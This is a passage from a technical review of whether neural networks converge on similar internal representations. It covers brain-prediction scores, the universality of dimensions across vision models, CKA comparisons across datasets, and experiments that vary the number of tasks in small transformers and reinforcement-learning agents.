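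Testing only on ordinary images can also miss differences between models. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* compared AlexNet, an older convolutional network, with a transformer. The share of variance they explained differed by at most 10 percentage points in any part of the visual cortex on images like those used for fitting, but by up to 25 points on synthetic images.

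A much stricter measure would not necessarily be better. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) points out that matching units one to one is likely to fail when a single network has to match several animals, because their brains differ. The measure needs some flexibility to allow for these individual differences, but it is difficult to add that flexibility without also removing the differences between networks that the study is meant to detect.

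Brain scores can also differ when networks behave alike. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), researchers adjusted two trained networks so that their scores for predicting IT changed substantially, while their top labels stayed the same for at least 94 per cent of images. Architecture, objective and data therefore do not fully determine a network's score, which makes small score differences between diets hard to interpret when there is only one network per diet.

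### From brain scores to convergence

Two networks can both resemble a brain without resembling each other. Suppose their predictions for a voxel each have a correlation of r with its true response. The correlation between the two sets of predictions can then be as low as

2r² − 1

If two networks' predictions each correlate with the same brain responses at r = 0.9, the predictions must correlate with each other at 0.62 or higher. If r is 0.48, about where Gokce and Schrimpf's curve levels off, the lower limit is −0.54, so the predictions could be unrelated. This is the worst case, and networks that see the same images will probably agree more, but their scores alone do not guarantee it. The predictions also leave out everything in the networks that the regression ignores.

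In these studies, a poor match with the brain is more informative than a good one, because a linear fit can correct many differences in scale and arrangement but cannot restore information the network has discarded. The poor scores of networks trained on faces or digits suggest that they lack features the brain uses. The small effect of the objective suggests that several objectives preserve such features, though possibly in different arrangements.

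The improvement from satellite and cell images supports a limited form of the common-world explanation. Satellite images of cities and microscope images of cells have almost no subjects in common, yet a network trained on either learns something that helps predict human vision. Raugel and colleagues compared the networks only with brains, however, so the two networks may have learned different useful features. To find out, researchers have to compare networks with one another, as *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* does with most of the networks from the 2024 study.

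Changing the training diet can also change the breadth of a network's goals, so the diet results do not show that data matters more than breadth of goals. A network trained to tell millions of faces apart can discard whatever distinguishes a chair from a tree, but the same objective applied to a mixture of objects, scenes and faces requires it to keep many more distinctions. The narrowest diets in these studies also gave the network the narrowest tasks, so either the data or the tasks could explain their low scores.

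## Vision models that differ in architecture, objective or training images

Most direct comparisons between networks use published vision models, whose training objectives vary much more than those of language models. Researchers choose groups of models that differ in only one respect and check whether that difference affects how similar the models' representations are.

### Strong models and weak models

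Huh and colleagues found that stronger vision models are more alike, but they did not separate the effects of architecture, objective and training images. They tested 78 models on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80 per cent of the best model's score. They then measured how much models of similar ability agreed on the 10 nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places.

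The mix of models in the collection complicates this result. Sixty of the 78 models are ResNets with a contrastive objective, and they differ mainly in their training images. A few learned from ImageNet or Places, but many learned from computer-generated images. The weak models may therefore be weak because of their training images, and there is little reason to expect two networks trained on different kinds of artificial images to resemble each other. Another 17 models are vision transformers, which probably make up much of the strongest group. The strong models may thus have an architecture and training on real photographs in common, as well as their competence. The multitask scaling hypothesis predicts that competent models will agree, but so does the simpler hypothesis that training on real photographs makes models both more competent and more alike.

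### Scoring how often a dimension recurs

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner and colleagues tried to isolate each factor. They gave 162 models the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. The photographs came from THINGS, a database that is not one of the usual training sets.

For each model, they took the representations in the second-to-last layer and calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs i and j:

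S(i, j) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the two representations and σ is a scale chosen for each model. The similarity is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 for very distant ones. They then looked for a matrix W, with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries, such that

S ≈ WWᵀ

Each column of W is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to that dimension. For photographs of a dog, a wolf, a car and a bus, an animal dimension (1, 1, 0, 0) and a vehicle dimension (0, 0, 1, 1) would describe a model that represents the two animals as alike, the two vehicles as alike, and animals and vehicles as unrelated.

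To compare two models, they paired each of the 50 dimensions in one with a dimension in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total agreement. The agreement between paired dimensions w and v is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

(w · v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²)

The universality of a dimension is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models. For example, if the animal dimension's partner in another model is (1, 0.5, 0, 0), their agreement is 1.5² / (2 × 1.25) = 0.90.

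Lists without negative numbers often overlap by chance. A dimension for small things, (1, 0, 1, 0), has an agreement of 0.25 with the animal dimension even though size and kind are unrelated here. Shuffling the four items gives an average agreement of 0.33, so 0.25 is no better than chance. Mahner and colleagues corrected for this by calibrating the scores against shuffled photographs.

Most models had a mixture of common and unusual dimensions. To find out what the dimensions represent, the researchers showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions. People could find no pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. About 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food, sometimes together with appearance. So the dimensions that models share mainly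 represent kinds of objects, as in the comparisons of images with text.

The universal dimensions are only part of what a model represents, and they are no more important than the rest. Removing one worsened the description of a model's similarities about as much as removing a dimension that few other models had.

### One factor at a time

Mahner and colleagues scored each model by the average universality of its 50 dimensions. This score was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation of −0.04 across 101 models) and to the number of parameters (0.08 across all 162). They then compared groups of models that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect.

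| What differs | Models compared | Size of effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Task | 23 networks from the Taskonomy project, each with one task | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other label-free objective | 10 ResNets trained on ImageNet | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 transformers trained on the same captioned pictures | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
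| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | 12 models, matched by architecture | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

In this table, ω² estimates the share of the variation between models that the grouping explains, and g is the difference between two group averages, in standard deviations. The p-values are corrected for running five tests.

The architecture comparison is the largest. It includes 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, six MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor the transformer's attention mechanism) and three hybrids, all trained on the same photographs with the same labels. The 95 per cent confidence interval for ω² runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so architecture could still have a moderate effect, but evidently not a dominant one. A common architecture is therefore unlikely to explain most of what these models share.

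Seven CLIP models had the same architecture and objective, but each learned from a different collection of captioned web images, some with about 400 million images and others with about 2 billion. Their universality scores varied less than those of seven models picked at random from the 162 (p = 0.009).

### What the null results can rule out

Several of these groups are too small for a null result to be strong evidence that they don't differ. With six models in each group, and after correcting for five tests, two groups must differ by about 1.8 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. The ImageNet comparison therefore doesn't rule out a true difference of about one standard deviation in either direction.

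The two non-significant comparisons of objectives are even weaker evidence of no effect, because the estimated effects are large. Contrastive networks scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than networks with other label-free objectives, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Without the correction for five tests, the p-value would be about 0.013. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. Their data support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that the objective makes no difference.

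The ImageNet comparison is also limited because ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K. The second group of models trained on the same kinds of picture as the first, plus many more. The two training sets differ in the number of pictures and categories, but not in where the pictures came from or how they were labelled. A lack of difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if they had trained on entirely separate photographs.

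The CLIP models were trained on different collections, but the comparison is with seven models picked at random, which differ in architecture, objective and data. Those should vary more than seven models that differ only in data, even if data matters a good deal. All seven collections also come from the web, where people tend to post similar kinds of pictures.

Another problem is that universality measures how much a model resembles the whole collection, so two groups can have equal universality without resembling each other. Suppose a collection contains 100 convolutional networks and 100 transformers, and that any two networks of the same kind have an agreement of 0.4, while networks of different kinds have an agreement of 0. Every network then has a universality of 99 × 0.4 / 199, or about 0.20. Comparing the two groups' scores would show no effect of architecture, even though architecture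 alone determines which networks agree.

The real models are not divided this sharply. When Mahner and colleagues left out whole families of models, the ranking by universality stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.83), so the scores do not depend mainly on closely related models. But *Measuring the Measures* compared ImageNet-trained networks directly and found that they resembled members of their own family more than other networks. Both results can be true, because a network may share some dimensions with nearly every other network and others only with its own family.

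### Varying the random start, the architecture and the task

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, used a different score and reached a similar conclusion. They split each layer of a network into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each component, they used ridge regression to predict its values from the activations of another network, and tested the prediction on images left out of the fit. A component's universality is

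universality = median over other networks of corr(predicted values, actual values)

They calculated this separately for several sets of networks, with the networks in each set differing in one main respect. They also predicted each component from brain scans of eight people and called the average correlation its brain similarity. All the predictions used 872 photographs that all eight people had seen in the scanner.

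| What differs within the set | Networks | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | After allowing for the order of the components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 20 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Task | 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random start, no training | 20 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In all three trained sets, most components had a universality near 0 and a small minority came close to 1. The overall pattern was therefore much the same whether the networks differed in architecture, in task or only in random initialization. Highly universal components appeared at every depth, including the last layers tested.

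The untrained networks also shared components, but these mostly reflected simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness, and their similarity to the brain was low. The correlation of 0.84 means that more universal components tended to match the brain better than less universal ones, but not necessarily that any of them matched it well.

Chen and Bonner also compared the 100 most universal components in a late layer with written captions of the photographs. The arrangement of the photographs in these components had a correlation of 0.37 with their arrangement by caption. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal components and 0.05 for the most universal components of untrained networks. Training had evidently led the networks to share some information about the content of the photographs.

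Regression makes this a more lenient test than the one-to-one pairing of dimensions that Mahner and colleagues used. Chen and Bonner found the same trends when they let each component match only a single unit, so the pattern does not depend on the regression. The two studies differ more on how much the shared part contributes to a network's geometry. Chen and Bonner's universal components tend to have the most variation, whereas Mahner and colleagues' universal dimensions carried no more weight than others. The studies divide up representations differently, which could explain this disagreement.

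The study's main weakness for our question is that the networks in each trained set learned from the same pictures, as Chen and Bonner acknowledge. For instance, the nine tasks all used ImageNet. The tasks may also be less varied than they look. A network that has to tell whether a photograph is upside down benefits from knowing what animals and cars look like the right way up, which also helps in naming them.

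As a first check on the role of training images, Chen and Bonner compared four networks that had the same architecture and objective but were trained on images of objects, scenes, places or faces. These networks also had some strongly shared components, and those components again matched the brain best. This suggests that networks can develop shared components without common training images, but four networks are too few to show how much common images add.

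### Similarity on one test set and another

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) tests whether networks that are alike on one set of test images are also alike on others. Ciernik and colleagues calculated the CKA of every pair among 64 vision models on 23 image collections, which included everyday photographs, aircraft and medical scans. They then correlated the scores between every pair of collections.

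This correlation measures how well the order and relative spacing of the scores are preserved from one collection of images to another, regardless of their level. If three pairs of models score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on photographs of objects and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on photographs of flowers, the correlation is 1, although every score has changed. The average correlation across all pairs of collections was 0.76.

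The training objective had the clearest influence on this stability. Relative similarities carried over best from one test set to another among models trained without labels or captions, and worst between models trained on labels and models trained on captions. Transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly. Models trained on captions were the most alike, but their relative similarities were less stable than those among models trained without labels or captions.

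Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, which do not help with images outside them. They also point out that the label-free objectives are unusually varied. This variety alone could raise the correlation, because the order of scores is easier to preserve when they are widely spread than when they are nearly equal.

The effect of the objective is also hard to separate from that of the data. Only the models trained on captions had used the largest collections, and none of those models had trained on either version of ImageNet. All the models trained on ImageNet-21K had learned from labels. The amount of data seemed to matter little among large, varied collections, but models trained on less varied images showed a noticeable change in stability.

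The study also limits the claim that strong models are alike, because many pairs of accurate models had low CKA on ImageNet. Accurate models were much more similar on collections of a single subject, such as flowers. This may be because a varied photograph offers many clues, and water in the background may be enough to suggest a boat, while telling related flowers apart may require specific features. Huh and colleagues measured agreement on only one collection, and a different one might have given a weaker trend.

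Mahner and colleagues found no link between accuracy and universality, but this does not directly contradict the 78-model result. Their correlation covers 101 models with a known ImageNet accuracy, nearly all of them reasonably competent. The older collection of 78 models had a much wider range of competence because it included many networks that had learned very little. Both results could hold if agreement rises steeply as networks first learn to recognise objects and then levels off.

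### Why diet can affect brain scores more than universality

Conwell and colleagues found that the training dataset had the largest effect on how well a network predicted brain activity. In the comparison of seven CLIP models, however, the choice of dataset hardly affected universality. This is partly because the CLIP datasets are all large and varied, while the datasets that most clearly reduced brain scores were narrow.

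Training on a narrow range of images seems to reduce universality too. Mahner and colleagues scored four networks that Konkle and Alvarez had trained on different image sets. The network trained only on faces scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Only one network was trained on each image set, so chance may explain some of this gap. All four scores are also far below the main collection's median of 0.22, so something besides the training images, perhaps the networks' older and simpler architecture, must also have lowered them.

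The two scores also measure different things. Suppose 20 of a model's 50 dimensions each have a universality of 0.4 and the other 30 have 0.1, for an average of 0.22. Training on different images might replace some of the 30 less common dimensions, so that the model distinguishes kitchen tools instead of breeds of dog. Its average universality would stay the same if the new dimensions were just as uncommon in other models. But if the brain region under study responds to tools, a regression could give the new dimensions large weights and predict the region's responses better.

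Across the 162 models, a model's average universality nevertheless had a correlation of 0.74 with how well it predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. This leaves about 45 per cent of the variation in brain scores unexplained, so training images could affect one score without much affecting the other.

The stage of training may also matter. Raugel and colleagues found that a network's size, the amount of training and the type of images it was trained on all affected how well it matched the brain, and that each factor changed the effect of the others. The networks matched early sensory areas first and needed much more data to match the prefrontal cortex. Published models have usually finished training, so comparisons between them may miss much of the effect of data.

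Mahner and colleagues think the link with brains plausibly arises because models and animals learn from the same visual world. They also found that further training to match human judgements of similarity raised universality in eight of nine models. But they acknowledge that their collection favours models built for tasks that people find useful. If most models in the collection already reflect human interests, making another model more human-like will also make it more typical of the collection. The link with brains is therefore as consistent with shared human purposes as with a shared visual world.

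### Narrow tasks and narrow pictures

The largest effect in the study by Mahner and colleagues came from Taskonomy, a computer-vision project that trained a separate ResNet for each of about two dozen tasks, including naming objects, estimating depth, finding edges and removing noise. The networks have the same architecture and learned from the same pictures, so they should differ only because of their tasks and chance variation between training runs.

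Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed in order by networks trained on three-dimensional structure, on geometric tasks such as finding vanishing points, and on two-dimensional image features such as edges. This grouping explained about 60 per cent of the variation. All the groups scored low, however, averaging 0.05 to 0.12 compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole collection.

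Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrowness of the tasks. The multitask scaling hypothesis would predict this, since a network that only removes noise doesn't need to identify the objects in a picture. But the training pictures were also narrow, because they all showed the insides of buildings. A network trained only on rooms has little chance to learn about animals or vehicles, whatever its task. Every Taskonomy network was trained on these pictures, so comparing them with each other cannot separate the effect of narrow tasks from that of narrow pictures.

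*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (Cadena, Willeke and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that the pictures matter. The study used 23 Taskonomy networks to predict the responses of single neurons in two visual areas of macaques, V1 and V4 (a middle stage of visual processing). The scene recognition network predicted V4 best (correlation 0.412), closely followed by the object recognition network (0.409). Networks trained on two of the tasks about flat image features predicted V4 no better than an untrained network. The choice of task mattered much less for V1, where even the worst group of tasks achieved at least 74 per cent of the best group's improvement over the untrained network.

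The researchers then tested networks trained on ImageNet, and all of them predicted V4 better than the best Taskonomy network. The highest correlation was 0.479, from a ResNet that was also trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input. A network trained without labels did about as well as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. These results suggest that training on indoor pictures limited how well the Taskonomy networks predicted V4, because the pictures differed even when the general kind of task was the same.

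The ImageNet networks had an advantage, though, because the monkeys were also looking at ImageNet photographs. Cadena and colleagues point out that all the Taskonomy networks shared the same disadvantage, and they assume that a task's effect does not depend on the training pictures. That is questionable, because naming objects is a narrower task when the pictures show only rooms, just as Konkle and Alvarez's objective was narrower with only faces.

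They also tested whether networks trained on different tasks kept different information, by predicting each neuron from two networks at once. For V4, each pair did better than the better of its two networks alone, by 3.9 per cent on average. Pairing a network with a copy of itself or with an untrained network helped less, so the improvement did not come only from having more activations to work with. The scene and object networks together reached 0.432, and adding a third network improved this by only about 0.4 per cent. A second task can therefore supply information that the first leaves out, until the tasks begin to overlap. Each network learned only one task, so the experiment does not show how a single network trained on both tasks would represent the pictures.

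## Experiments that vary the number of tasks in one artificial world

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained individual networks on different numbers of tasks, using questions about one map, to test how the number of tasks affects a network's representation. The results are the most direct evidence so far for the multitask scaling hypothesis, although all the tasks depend on the same two coordinates.

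### Seven kinds of question about one map

Park's world consists of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each city has two coordinates on a flat map, based on its longitude and latitude, and a label with a randomly chosen number, so the label contains no information about the city's location. Each line of the training data contains a question about some cities and its answer. For example, "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" means that the two cities are 769 map units apart.

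| Task | Answer | Changes to the map that leave every answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | Number | Shifting, rotating or mirroring it |
| Perimeter of a shape with cities as corners | Number | Shifting, rotating or mirroring it |
| Angle formed by three cities | 0 to 180 degrees | The same, and enlarging it |
| Area of a triangle of cities | Number | Shifting, rotating or mirroring it, and stretching it one way while squashing it equally the other way |
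| Compass direction from one city to another | One of eight | Shifting or enlarging it |
| Whether a city lies inside the area enclosed by others | True or false | Shifting, rotating, mirroring, stretching or slanting it |
| Whether two lines between cities cross | True or false | Shifting, rotating, mirroring, stretching or slanting it |

The networks are small six-layer transformers that read the text one character at a time and learn to predict the next character. They never receive coordinates. Park trained some on one kind of question, some on two or three kinds, and one on all seven.

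To obtain a city's representation, Park gave a network the beginning of a question followed by the city's label. The representation combines 256 activations, usually from layer 5, at the label's last digit and the punctuation mark after it. Park compared networks using linear CKA. Labels that begin with zero formed a separate cluster, so Park excluded those cities, leaving roughly 4,500. With that many inputs and 256 dimensions, the CKA expected by chance would be at most about 0.06.

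### From one task to three

Networks could learn six of the seven tasks when trained on one task at a time. For each of these six, a linear map could recover the cities' coordinates from the network's activations almost perfectly. But the representations looked very different from task to task when Park plotted their strongest directions. The cities formed thin threads after training on distance, a sheet after angle, separate clusters after compass direction, and a diffuse cloud after the inside task.

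CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, and the networks trained on the distance task were the least like the others. Even two networks trained on the same task from different random starts sometimes differed considerably.

When each network was trained on two tasks, every score in Park's main comparison was above 0.84. Networks trained on the same two tasks from different random starts scored at least 0.89, so the variation between starts had also shrunk.

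Some of these networks shared a task, which could make them alike, so Park also averaged the scores of only the pairs that shared no task, such as a network trained on distance and area and another trained on angle and compass direction. For one random start, this covered all 105 such pairs of two-task networks and all 70 of three-task networks. In layers 4 to 6, average CKA rose to about 0.85 with two tasks and stayed there with three. In layer 3, it kept rising. The pattern was the same for all three random starts.

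A network trained only on the line-crossing task never learned it, and its CKA with the other networks was close to zero. Park excluded this task from the averages, so the failure does not exaggerate the rise. Networks did learn the task when they trained on it alongside any of the others.

The multitask scaling hypothesis does not explain this, because any representation that supports both line crossing and distance also supports line crossing. A suitable representation therefore existed, but training on line crossing alone did not produce it. Park suggests that the network learns where the cities are from the easier tasks and can then use this information for the crossing task. If so, adding a second task affects which representations training can reach, as well as which ones are good enough for the tasks.

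### What the comparison holds equal

Every network trained on 42 million lines of text, regardless of its number of tasks. But Park generated a million different lines for each task and repeated them to reach that total, so with more tasks there were more different lines and each was repeated fewer times.

| | One task | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in training, counting repeats | 42 million | 42 million | 42 million |
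| Different lines | 1 million | 2 million | 3 million |
| Times each line appears | 42 | 21 | 14 |
| Lines per task, counting repeats | 42 million | 21 million | 14 million |

The rise in CKA might come from training on a larger number of different questions, but it cannot come from training for longer. Park concludes that task diversity caused the rise, "not just data quantity". Testing this would require training a network on two million different questions of one kind, which the study did not do.

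The extra lines probably don't explain the whole rise. A million distance questions mention each city about 400 times on average, and a few accurate distances to known cities are enough to locate a point on a map. The one-task networks also became accurate at their tasks. Their representations changed little after the first 15 per cent of training, by which time they had gone through their data about six times. Still, different lines might help smooth out a representation even after the network can answer accurately.

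The networks also have the same architecture, characters and city labels. Some pairs may have started from the same random connections, because Park's analysis by random start compares networks within each start. These similarities exist at every number of tasks, so they can't explain the rise by themselves, but they could contribute to the 0.85.

The network trained only on line crossing received the same labels as the others in nearly the same format, and trained for just as long, but had almost no similarity to them. A common format is therefore not enough to produce a high score, although this accidental check is imperfect because the network failed to learn its task. A better control would be to train a second network on a scrambled map, in which each label has another city's coordinates. If two networks aligned after learning different maps, the cause would have to be the format or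 the architecture.

A scrambled map would also address a larger limitation, which is that Park varied the number of tasks but never the world. Every task in the study uses the same two coordinates, so the networks always have a world in common. The experiment can show that additional tasks help networks represent a common world alike, but not that additional tasks would have this effect without a common world.

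### More tasks or better coverage

In the earlier four-variable example, adding tasks made networks more similar only when the new tasks required variables that the old tasks did not. That can't explain the rise in similarity in Park's experiment, because the one-task networks already represented both coordinates.

But the tasks also differ in how tightly they constrain the map's shape. Stretching the map to twice its width and squashing it to half its height would leave the area of every triangle unchanged, so a network trained only on areas could store this distorted map and still answer every question correctly. If the cities were originally spread equally in both directions, the CKA between the true and distorted maps would be only 0.75. Adding a task about angles would rule out the distortion. So better coverage could explain some of the rise, if coverage includes fixing the map's proportions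 as well as its two variables.

It does not explain why the distance networks were so unusual. Distances determine the map up to shifts, rotations and reflections, all of which CKA ignores. The distance networks must therefore have differed from the others in how strongly they represented the coordinates, or in what else they represented. Park found large differences between networks in directions that are not used to recover the coordinates. In the network trained on all seven tasks, the strongest directions looked like a world map even without being fitted to the true coordinates. Additional tasks seem to have made the map more prominent relative to everything else.

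The levelling-off after two tasks is hard to interpret. It could occur because two tasks together already determine the map, leaving little for a third to add. The scores were also close to their ceiling, since even networks trained on the same two tasks scored as low as 0.89. We therefore can't infer from this result how many tasks networks would need in a world with more variables.

A stronger test would train one network on, say, ten tasks that depend only on longitude and another on ten that depend only on latitude. If the number of tasks is what matters, these networks should be more alike than networks with one task of each kind. If coverage matters instead, they should have little in common however many tasks they learn.

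It would also help to know which part of the geometry the networks share. Park measured similarity only with CKA. Two networks could score highly on it because both have a clear world map along their highest-variance directions, even if they place different cities nearest to Lyon.

### Adding a hundred cities to a finished map

The second half of the study tests whether the tasks in the seven-task network share one map. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, collectively called Atlantis, and continued training the network on questions about them. In the first experiment, these questions came from a single task. If all the tasks use the same representation of a city, a network that learns an Atlantis city's location from angles should also be able to calculate its distance from Paris.

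The additional training used 100,000 lines that each mentioned at least one new city. Park mixed in 20,000 of the original lines, so that the network would not forget what it had learned, and 256 lines from each task about the old cities. For tasks with numerical answers, Park scored the improvement as

improvement = log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error on old cities)

A score of 0 means the network is no better at questions about Atlantis than before, and 1 means it answers them as well as questions about ordinary cities. For example, if the error on Atlantis falls from 1,000 to 100 and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the score is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5.

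Training on angles improved the network's answers about Atlantis on all the tasks, while training on distances improved only its answers about distances. What the network learned from one task tended to carry over better to another if separate networks, each trained on only one of those tasks, had similar representations. This is surprising because the network had learned all seven tasks together and appeared to have one map for all of them.

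Park then trained copies of the network on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks. Training on a pair should work as well on any task as training on the better of its two members alone. For example, if angle training alone scored 0.6 on compass directions and distance training alone scored 0.1, training on both should score about 0.6. Pairs that included distance often scored worse than their better member, so adding correct information about distances often made the network worse at using the new cities in other tasks.

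The new cities' representations showed a similar problem. Park fitted a linear map from activations to coordinates using 4,000 ordinary cities, then applied it to Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the additional training had included distances as when it had not. When Atlantis was in the training data from the start, the network represented it as accurately as any other place, so its location in the ocean does not explain the errors. A network twice as wide, with about four times as many parameters, also did worse when the additional training included distances, so limited capacity is probably not the cause either.

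Park calls distance a "divergent" task because networks trained on it alone have representations unlike those of networks trained on other tasks. The proposed explanation is that training on distances stores the new cities in directions outside the common map, where the network can't use them for the other tasks. Park acknowledges that the evidence for this is correlational. It also comes from only one divergent task, so another peculiarity of distance questions could be responsible.

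Even so, the experiment limits what we can infer from a high similarity score. The seven-task network had a clear map of the old cities, but it could learn to answer distance questions about new cities without placing them correctly on that map. Its tasks were therefore less unified than the map suggested. CKA between finished networks would not reveal this, because it compares how they represent cities they already know.

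### Permutations and whole numbers

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tasks over a wider range. They trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks. The tasks involved either whole numbers (for example, addition and finding remainders) or permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. One permutation task is to count descents, the places where a number is followed by a smaller one. For example, the ordering 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents.

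They tested whether a linear map could predict properties the network had not trained on. With whole numbers, the share of variance explained rose from 20 per cent after training on one task to 37 per cent after 16. With permutations, it rose from 21 per cent with one task to 31 per cent with eight, then fell to 30 per cent with 16. An untrained network reached 22 per cent on permutations, so training on a single task added nothing by this measure.

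These figures concern what a network's representation contains. Meng and colleagues also compared permutation networks with one another, using CKA on 4,096 permutations.

| Networks compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| One task each, no specified relation between the tasks | 0.09 |
| One task each, mathematically related tasks | 0.14 |
| Four tasks each, none in common, no related pairs | 0.29 |
| Four tasks each, none in common, four related pairs | 0.36 |

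Networks with four tasks were more alike than networks with one, as the multitask scaling hypothesis predicts. However, the scores come from separate experiments. The one-task averages use only networks with different random seeds, while the four-task comparisons appear to use networks with the same seed, which could account for some of the increase. In the four-task experiment, whether the networks' tasks were related made no consistent difference. CKA fell slightly with one or two related pairs before rising with four, and it was higher with four related pairs than with none in only seven of the twelve comparisons.

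The scores are also far below the 0.85 that Park found with only two tasks. One likely reason is that permutations have many more properties than cities on a flat map. Counting descents gives little information about which numbers are in their original positions, so networks trained on different tasks can discard different information. These networks may also have learned their tasks less thoroughly than Park's.

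A further test supports the idea that the one-task networks used different information. The number of descents in a permutation equals the number of "recoils" in its inverse, the permutation that undoes it. When the researchers gave a permutation to the descents network and its inverse to the recoils network, CKA was higher than when both received the same permutation. The appropriate transformation raised CKA for all eight pairs of related tasks. The networks had learned partly similar ways of representing their inputs but applied them to different aspects of a permutation.

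Meng and colleagues, like Park, kept the total amount of training constant, so networks with more tasks had less practice at each one. In the whole-number experiments, accuracy on addition fell from 86 per cent with eight tasks to 35 per cent with 16. Further experiments suggest that the choice of tasks matters as well as their number. After 20 examples of subtracting 1, networks previously trained on eight tasks got 72 per cent of new cases right, compared with 0.3 per cent for networks trained on four. Unlike the four, the eight tasks included adding 1, and without it accuracy fell to 17 per cent. Networks trained on all 16 tasks reached only 21 per cent, or 36 per cent with twice as much training.

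### More labels and more channels

Another way to vary the tasks is to change the labels on a fixed set of pictures. For *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) created 800,000 pictures that each contain a shape and a digit and vary in colour. They trained pairs of ResNets on these pictures and varied which attributes each network learned to name. In the first condition, one network learned the shape and the other the digit. In the second, each network learned two attributes, one of them shared. In the third, both networks learned all three attributes.

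CKA rose from each condition to the next. Since the pictures never changed, the tasks must have caused the increase. But each step gave the networks both more attributes to learn and more attributes in common, and by the third condition their tasks were identical. The design can't separate these two effects because it has only three attributes, so any two pairs of them must overlap. Comparing networks that each learn two attributes with none in common requires at least four. Park's seven tasks made this kind of comparison possible.

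In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied how demanding the same task was for networks. This is the study that *Contravariance Theory* cites in support of the contravariance principle. In one task, a network receives a series of signals on several channels and must remember the latest signal on each. They increased the number of channels from 3 to 32 and trained 50 networks from different random starts in each condition. They stopped training each network when it reached a set level of error, so that networks with the same task had similar accuracy.

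Adding channels made the networks' activity change over time in more similar ways, as the principle predicts. But each new channel also added a variable for the network to store, so coverage grew along with the number of demands.

Another experiment came closer to adding a task without changing the world. Networks compared two pulses separated by a delay and reported which was larger. When they also had to report the size of the difference, networks with different random starts again became more alike in how their activity changed. The second task used the same two pulses, but it required the networks to remember information they could discard in the first.

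The results were less consistent for representational similarity, which is what the Platonic hypothesis is about. Harder tasks did not reliably make the networks more similar when Huang and colleagues compared activations by finding the best-correlated directions in two networks, ignoring the order of the activations in time. Huang and colleagues argue that a recurrent network's computation lies in how its activity changes, so representations at single moments can miss what the networks have in common. That may be right, but the study then supports convergence in dynamics more than convergence in representations.

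### Agents with different numbers of goals

Reinforcement learning provides another test, because the same agent can learn to pursue several goals in one environment. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied agents that estimate how much reward to expect from each action. The researchers asked how many goals an agent needs before its estimates determine a complete model of how the environment works.

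Let Q(s, a, g) be the agent's estimate of the total reward from taking action a in state s while pursuing goal g, with later rewards counting for less. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, then

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

where the sum is over all possible next states, and M(s′, g) is the reward for reaching s′ plus the expected reward from continuing from there. Each goal provides one equation about the same unknown probabilities.

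For example, suppose an action can lead to room A, B or C. For the first goal, reaching A is worth 1 and reaching B or C is worth 0.5. If the agent estimates the action's value at 0.7, the probability of reaching A must be 0.4. The estimate does not show how the remaining 0.6 is divided between B and C, and adding more goals for which B and C have equal value would not help. Adding one goal for which only B has value would reveal the probability of reaching B, and therefore C.

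The theorems reflect this difference between number and coverage. When there are finitely many states and each action has only one possible outcome, one goal is generally enough if it gives each state a distinguishable value. If outcomes are random, the theorems require at least as many goals as states, and the goals must value the states in sufficiently different ways. For random environments with continuous states, Letcher and colleagues conclude that coverage matters rather than the number of goals.

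The theory was tested in a simulated building with four rooms. One goal was enough to recover an almost perfect model when movement was predictable. Four goals were enough when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 were enough when the agent could be teleported. With a simulated robot arm, four goals about position were enough to recover an accurate model that also covered speed, although no reward had depended on speed.

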